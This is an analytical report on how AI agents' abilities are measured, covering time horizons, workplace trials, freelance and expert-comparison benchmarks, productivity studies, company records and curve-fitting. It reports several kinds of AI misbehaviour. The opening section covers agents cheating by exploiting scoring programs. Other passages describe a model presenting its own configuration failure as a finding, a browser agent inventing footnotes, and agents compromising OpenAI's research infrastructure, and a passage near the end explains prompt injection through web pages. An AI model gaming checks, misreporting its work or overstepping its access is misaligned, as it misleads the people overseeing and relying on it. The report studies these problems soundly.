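An agent can also pass METR's tasks by exploiting the scoring program. METR searches its records for such cheating by hand and with language models and keywords. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. Rare cheating hardly affects the horizon, but when cheating is common, METR's choice of how to count it can determine the result.

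For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in four and cheats in two. The success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 50% if it leaves those attempts out and 60% if it counts them as successes. With a slope like GPT-5's, the corresponding horizons are about 5, 8 and 13 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted its cheating, and none of the options is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have completed the task honestly if the loophole had been closed. Leaving out the attempts means assuming the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

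Employers would naturally count a partly completed task as a failure. An agent that marks an expense claim as approved without attaching the receipt has not filed the claim. More generous counts also deserve some weight when judging how capable a model is.

Whichever rule METR chooses, its reviewers have to find the cheating first. If an agent cheated in 60% of its runs, missing one case in ten would add six percentage points to its success rate. An agent that has learned to cheat in training may be good at making the result look legitimate.

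## Trials on real work

A scoring program may accept work that nobody would use, so several organisations have given models jobs that people do for pay and asked people to judge the results as they would a colleague's or contractor's.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

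An October round tested slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. At 100%, Epoch would be content to hand the task over. If an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes on every task.

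The requirements the models missed may well have been the harder ones. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs never returned an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. The second mistake is worse, because a supervisor would have drawn a false conclusion from the write-up unless she also checked the runs.

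Taste was another weakness. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, though open-weight models struggled even with that.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is the clearest case of automation in the exercise, but the 65% average excludes it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

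Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks to the agents available in February. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again.

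The third task looked the easiest, since it only involved copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. It usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension could not copy and paste the whole text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished post to more than ten thousand subscribers, but Ho was watching and could step in.

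The February and October tasks were different, so the two rounds don't give a rate of progress. Both rounds also come from one small research organisation, whose work is unusual.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications among the fields. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work at least as good.

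The first scores, in autumn 2025, were close to zero. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.5% for the agent Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Those scores correspond to six, five and four successes out of 240 projects, so the ranking means very little. According to Scale AI, the successes mostly involved generating audio or images, such as sound effects and logos, plus some reports and data work. Agents could make something new from a simple request but failed when they had to edit existing material or follow a detailed brief with many steps.

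Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The best agent's odds of success had risen about 7.5-fold, from 0.026 to 0.19. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds took a year to rise 5.8-fold. The comparison slightly overstates the RLI agents' progress, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models a better harness. At a success rate of 2.5%, a few projects make a large difference to the odds, but the jump is too large to be chance.

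Fable 5 still fell short on about five projects in six. Anthropic has released two newer versions of the model since June, and both may well do better.

### Blind comparison with experts

OpenAI's GDPval produces much higher numbers. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The professionals who helped write the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The tasks call for work such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts.

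Expert graders see a model's work and a professional's work without knowing which is which. They rate the model's as better, as good or worse, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains. The usual score adds the first two:

score = (times better + times as good) / all comparisons

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, ahead of GPT-5 with 38.8% and GPT-4o with 12.4%. These figures include ties, although TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* calls them wins. The graders therefore preferred the professional's work to Opus 4.1's slightly more than half the time. Models lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions, and some left out files the task required.

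Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83.0% in March 2026, which means graders preferred the professional's work in about one comparison in six. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, on which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 1,890 points. Those points rank models against one another, so they can't be converted into a success rate against experts.

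### Why the same model can look brilliant or useless

GPT-5 equalled or beat professionals on 38.8% of GDPval tasks and on 1.7% of RLI projects, and both results date from the same autumn. The tests differ in several ways at once:

| | Epoch's tasks | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Research, data tools, graphics | Freelance projects, many of them visual | Documents, slides, spreadsheets |
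| Information supplied | About what a new employee gets | A real freelance project | A well-specified task |
| Standard | Every requirement for an employee's work | At least as good as the paid professional's, and acceptable to a client | Better than the professional's, or as good |
| First result | None of three tasks usable (February 2026) | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Later result | None of six models met the standard (November 2026) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |

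The type of work probably explains much of the gap. Language models have had far more training in writing sales forecasts than in animating product videos or drawing building plans, and they are worse at finding mistakes in a video than in a forecast.

The amount of detail in the brief also matters. A GDPval-style expense claim would come with the receipts, the company's rules and a description of the finished form. In an ordinary office, the employee would write "can you do my Berlin expenses?" and the agent would have to find all of that. In his February essay, Ho argues that such tidy tasks are hard to avoid, because researchers can run a test quickly and repeatedly only if its tasks are clean and have clear end points. He points out that GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval without any large effect on the economy. This is fairly weak evidence for his explanation, since companies take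 time to adopt even a technology that works, but the failures on Epoch's tasks also support it.

The two trials also differ in what graders judge. Comparing a model's work with an expert's does not show whether a client would accept either. If each writes a market report with one wrong figure, a grader may prefer the model's because it is better organised, but a client would send both back. A small business might happily use a model's plain logo even though a designer's version was nicer, and a comparison would count that as a loss for the model. A comparison also counts a narrow defeat and a disastrous one the same, which matters to anyone who plans to use the work without reading it first. The RLI is stricter because its evaluators ask for work that a client would accept and that also matches a professional's.

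Experts who don't know which work a machine made can't penalize it for that. But when they read two finished documents side by side, they may miss an error that the person using the document would discover a week later. Epoch has a strong reason to look for such errors because it publishes its work under its own name. However, its staff were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs, which probably affected their judgment.

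GDPval is the most relevant of the three to employers who want a good first draft from a clear request, while the RLI and Epoch's tasks are more relevant to those who want to hand over a whole job with no further involvement until it is finished.

### How much faster people work with AI

In all three tests, the AI works alone. Most people who use AI at work stay involved, so measuring how much it helps them requires a different kind of experiment.

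METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about a fifth. The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with companies' own reports of speed-up, which often depend on what staff believe.

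METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others joined but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who applied.

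A trial understates the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time. If she withholds three of those five tasks from the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven falls to 14%.

Working with several agents at once causes a different problem. If a developer supervises three tasks during the same 90 minutes and records 90 minutes for each, her records show four and a half hours of work. The trial would then overstate how long the tasks took with AI.

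METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. The conclusion that there is a speedup seems fairly safe. Developers' refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour is some evidence that they find it useful, although the first trial shows that they can be wrong about how much time it saves.

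### The November 2026 pilot

METR then piloted a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training a model). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

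This solves most of the problems that spoiled the second trial. Participants can't withhold tasks, because there is only one. METR also compares results at a given number of hours, so it doesn't need to divide a participant's time between several tasks.

The 1.8 speed-up compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. It also comes from a task that suits AI unusually well, because a script's running time is easy to measure. And a speed-up of 1.8 doesn't mean the final result was 1.8 times better. Optimisation usually brings large gains early and small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group gained almost nothing in its last three hours, Fable 5 needed only a slightly better result to save those three hours.

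Researchers also do many things besides writing code, and a faster tool for one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate by how much:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the overall speed-up, β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, and g is the speed-up on coding. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work, such as deciding what to test.

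For a researcher who spends half her time coding, the benefit of faster coding depends on σ. If every project needs fixed amounts of code and thought, σ is zero, and tripling her coding speed makes her 1.5 times faster overall. If σ is 2, because she can replace careful planning with many quick experiments, the same tripling makes her twice as fast. With coding 100 times faster, she works about 2 times faster in the first case and about 50 times faster in the second. METR says it does not know which case is closer to AI research, so it calculates results for a range of σ values.

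Faster work is also not always more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed people in May about speed and value separately, defining value as what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. An analyst who makes ten charts in the time she used to need for one is ten times faster, but her employer may have wanted only one.

### Speeding up a worker or replacing her

An agent can save someone a lot of time even if it is much too unreliable to work alone. Suppose the expense claim takes an employee 60 minutes by hand, while checking an agent's attempt takes 15. If the attempt is wrong, she starts again herself. Her average time is then

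15 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

where p is the agent's chance of getting the claim right. With p at 10%, she needs 69 minutes and would have been better off without the agent. The two methods are equal at 25%. At 50% she saves a quarter of an hour, and at 90% she needs only 21 minutes and works almost three times as fast. This may be part of the reason why the programmers in METR's first trial lost time while later ones seem to have gained it, since a moderate improvement in the tools can turn a loss into a gain.

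In each of these cases, an employee still has to review the AI's work. Even at 90% accuracy, she has to check every claim to find the 10% that are wrong. Artificial Analysis mentions estimates that models do some professional tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but the 15 minutes of checking would remain even if the agent finished instantly. Checking can also take much longer. Ho decided that correcting Claude's article would take more effort than writing a new one.

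In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tests for full automation by asking what would happen if the people left. She notes that without human labour, output in every major sector of the economy would fall by 100%, as has always been the case. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but it would stand idle if nobody operated it. She calls the first point at which the loss is less than total "adequacy". Her definition of full automation for AI research is much stricter, requiring that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

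By this test, the speed-up in METR's pilot is compatible with the low scores on real jobs, because a tool could make every researcher at a company ten times faster and the company could still produce nothing without them.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could carry out a whole research project without people. The models had to find a new training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. They ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement in the human paper. This early version of the test covers a single discovery, which was good enough to publish, and most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not have matched it either. But the models had trouble deciding what to try to improve and how, which had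 been settled in advance in METR's pilot.

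## Records of agents in everyday use

Company logs and staff surveys cover real work, and far more of it than any trial. But people give agents the jobs they expect them to manage, rather than assigning tasks at random, and they step in when something goes wrong. A rising success rate may therefore mean that the agents have improved or that their users have learned what to ask for.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

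The most detailed records come from two reports on OpenAI's own research staff. OpenAI published the first, *Research acceleration* (2026), in September and the second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

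Both the task lengths and the successes are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI measured task length by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and had an AI classifier judge whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find, and left out uncertain cases. The records show when a script runs after an agent repairs it, but may show nothing for months about the outcome of a research direction an agent suggested. The success rates therefore probably lean towards work that is easy to check, where agents do best. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports do not form a single series.

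Success also varied with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to the September report, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, so the averages provide little evidence about whether agents can decide what to research.

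EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. That alone could greatly change the success rate. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If routine tasks grew from 5% of the total to 43%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46%. But the September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which should have made success harder, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

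Researchers use agents much more than before. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Part of that increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, and agents that run without making progress still add to both the workdays and the dollar value.

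OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial believed it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey at Anthropic for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Changes in researchers' behaviour are a better sign that the agents are useful. Posts to one of OpenAI's main technical-support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments.

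Researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgement. Interviewees complained about "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Do the records contradict the time horizons?

Naam argues that data like these show that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He estimates METR-style time horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with horizons from company records. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, are more than 110 times as long as those from either company's records.

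He also puts the leading models' benchmark-based horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates give a similar answer. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to fit it. The calculation below treats the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges:

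| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The benchmark figure in the ratio is also plausible. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's slope would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours, which is 35 times Naam's 12 minutes. His arithmetic holds up, but the two figures in the ratio measure different things.

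Logs of real use include some tasks that are impossible or that fail because the user changes her mind, which benchmark designers try to remove. If 15% of the delegated tasks could not have succeeded, OpenAI's October figures would imply an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes on the remaining tasks, twice the figure in the table. If the share were 25%, the horizon would be nearly an hour. Naam replies to this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks alone cannot explain a 33-fold gap unless they are very common.

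The human times also differ. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas a company may be thinking of a researcher who already knows the code. If newcomers take three times as long, adjusting for this and for the 15% of tasks that are impossible would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 5 and 6. Both adjustments are guesses, but neither is extreme.

The two sources also define success differently. OpenAI's headline rates don't count a task as a success if a person intervened, even if a single sentence was enough to correct the agent. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% success rate without help would imply a total success rate above 70%. METR's agents get no help either, but their instructions are complete from the start.

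The way researchers choose tasks for agents could raise or lower the success rate. Researchers may keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, which would raise it. But someone who can run four agents at once has little reason not to try a task that will probably fail, and those failures lower it.

The table also helps check Naam's claim that the gap is widening. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with about every 3.6 months on METR's latest chart. The 80% horizon barely changed. Naam uses the 80% horizon, which is more useful to anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised, but impossible tasks lower it most. Here it is also extrapolated far beyond the data, so a small change in either success rate would change it a lot.

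Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over a week of someone's job. It is much less certain that the gap is as large as 33-fold, and at 50% success the company records fit exponential growth reasonably well. Anthropic has not released comparable data. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but calculating a horizon would also require the task lengths.

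### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Completing more tasks does not necessarily speed up research, because the work agents don't do can still delay it. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps even as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

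Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share, weighted by the time the tasks would take a human, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. However, some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted delegated tasks, so this figure doesn't show that Google's agents are far worse than OpenAI's. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the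 company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported his comments, which came from an interview published on 29 November. The two statements can both be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing much of the work needed just to keep progress steady. Something may also have changed in the weeks between them. But the October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements.

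The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

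METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

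METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. However, the attribution to AI is the weakest step in the argument, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare with, and METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

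Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The company's reason, as quoted by METR, is that the material could speed up other AI developers. Even full publication might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's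 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The finding surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He grants that released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. This may be why Epoch AI's public index shows little sign of further acceleration, while METR found further acceleration inside Anthropic.

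In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Some economists expect a shortage of compute for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra research labour. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in compute rules out the strongest version of this view, but the shortage could still slow progress later. His argument depends on METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI labour. If better training methods would have arrived anyway, the speed-up is weaker evidence of what AI labour can do.

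Anthropic seems likely to have sped up somewhat, and AI probably contributed. It is still unclear whether the speedup factor is closer to 1.4 or 2. Google's index has stayed steady, so the whole industry may not have sped up equally.

### Browser agents in public use

Everyday use of agents outside the AI companies is easiest to document for programming. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Even OpenAI's staff mostly kept using ChatGPT for the first few months after Codex's release, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

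The largest study of browser agents is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), by Yang and colleagues at Harvard and Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. They examined hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions. Personal matters accounted for 55% of requests to the agent, professional work for 30% and education for 16%. The two largest specific categories, online courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22%. The typical task given to a browser agent in 2025 was therefore much smaller than the week-long projects that dominate the forecasts.

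These counts cover what people asked for, not what the agent finished. The best evidence on completion is still *Computer Agent Arena*, where the leading agent succeeded on 52% of users' own tasks. That study is just as dated, and its volunteers were trying out a research tool, not relying on it to get something done.

Neither study measures how often an agent hands work back to the user, which largely determines how much time it saves. OpenAI designed Operator to ask the user to take over for passwords and payment details. Two interruptions in ten minutes might cancel out the time saved on buying a kettle, but they would matter little to someone comparing forty suppliers.

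### Logins, blocked sites, costs and mistakes

Most useful work on the web requires logging in. If the user signs in and lets the agent continue, it can usually do anything she can do on that site, because few sites offer accounts with limited permissions, such as one that can prepare an order but not place it. Without access to her accounts, the agent can do little more than search.

Sites can also block agents. CAPTCHAs have already forced OSWorld to replace some of its test sites. Shops have commercial reasons to object too, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping on its site, arguing that Comet hid that it was an agent. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's access. A more capable model does not solve this problem, because the agent would still lack the site's permission.

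Agents cost too much for many small errands. Claude Fable 5's fees came to nearly $6 per task on Browser Use's test, which is cheap if it saves an hour of an accountant's time but too expensive for finding a cheaper train. OpenAI's median researcher can use $2,400 worth of agents a day because her time and the computers she works with are extremely expensive.

Mistakes on the live web are harder to undo than mistakes in code, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version. A company can't take back an email that customers have read, for example. If an agent made one such mistake in every 1,000 tasks, a company running 500 tasks a day would average one every two days. Even AI companies have had trouble containing their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its training service and paused RL for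 two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Hostile instructions are a danger particular to agents that read other people's pages. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of the same input, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore. Someone can therefore put text on a page or in an email to try to redirect any agent that reads it. The harm depends on what the agent can access. An agent without account access might return a misleading summary, but one that is signed in to the user's email could give away private messages.

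Developers train models to ignore such text, add programs that scan for it, and require confirmation before risky actions. Users can limit the agent to sites they trust or give it an account with little in it. None of these measures gives full protection, and the safer ones make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that files expenses has to read receipts sent by strangers, so the company using it must either restrict what it can do after reading them or have someone supervise it.

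## Fitting curves to past progress

To estimate when agents will be able to do more than they can now, a forecaster usually plots some measure of past progress against time, fits a curve and extends it. The forecaster chooses the measure, the models to include (normally those that set a record on release), a family of curves, such as straight lines or S-shapes, and a rule for measuring errors. A computer then finds the curve in that family with the smallest errors. These choices often matter more than the data, because two curves can fit the past about equally well and still differ tenfold two years later.

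### Scores with a ceiling

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, even if the agent keeps improving at the same pace. Take an imaginary agent whose 50% time horizon doubles every year. If its success falls with task length according to METR's curve with an exponent of 1, its results are as follows:

| Year | 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% |
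| 1 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 94% |

The time horizon doubles every year, but the yearly gain in the last column shrinks from 17 points to 5, which a reader could easily mistake for a plateau.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right measure depends on what the user values. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours wants it to be right as often as possible over that interval, and will notice less and less difference as models improve. Another engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible job will keep benefiting from the improvements.

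They also show how steady progress can lie behind a flattening score. If an answer takes T tokens and the model must get every one right, then

accuracy ≈ e^(−A × T × C^(−α))

where C is training compute and A and α are constants. Once errors are rare, the error rate is close to A × T × C^(−α), so every halving of the errors takes the same multiple of compute. With standard estimates for pre-training, that multiple is about 90. This treats tokens as independent and the training method as fixed, and the second assumption has not held. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate fell from 27.5% for Claude Opus 4 to 3.0% for Claude Opus 5 in 14 months. That is 3.2 halvings, which by this formula would have taken nearly two million times as much compute. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods.

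Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no upper limit, so they avoid this artificial flattening. But a forecaster who uses them has to work out from the data alone whether progress is heading for a ceiling, which is hard to do until the ceiling is near.

### Exponentials and early sigmoids

A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every period. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts in almost the same way and then levels off:

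h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the turning point, where h is half of L. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the formula reduces to L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is an exponential. The table compares the two curves for a ceiling of eight hours, with time measured in units of the early doubling time.

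| Doubling times from the turning point | Exponential (hours) | Sigmoid (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| −2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 6.4 |

The curves differ by only 20% two doubling times before the turning point. METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 changed GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, so nobody could reliably detect a 20% difference from one or two models. By two doubling times after the turning point, the exponential is five times as high as the other curve, and it is clear which one fits.

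A bend in the data can also come from how progress is measured, as with the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found in the difficulty of METR's tasks.

### A turning point in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) is the best-known statistical case for a plateau. It fitted a single sigmoid to METR's published horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The fitted curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out, whereas METR had also tried a sigmoid and found a turning point far in the future.

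Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two fits measure error. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. If a curve gives 8 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, and 144 minutes for a newer one whose horizon is 160, the squared errors are 16 and 256. The 10% error on the newer model counts 16 times as much as the 100% error on the older one. Their sigmoid was therefore fitted mostly to the newest models, whose horizons lay close to a straight line on a chart with a linear scale, and the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid can match such a line.

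The paper compares five curves by mean squared error. The last column gives the square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 |
| Sigmoid base × sigmoid reasoning | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Flexible curves for both parts | 512 | 23 |
| Exponential base × exponential reasoning | 2,875 | 54 |

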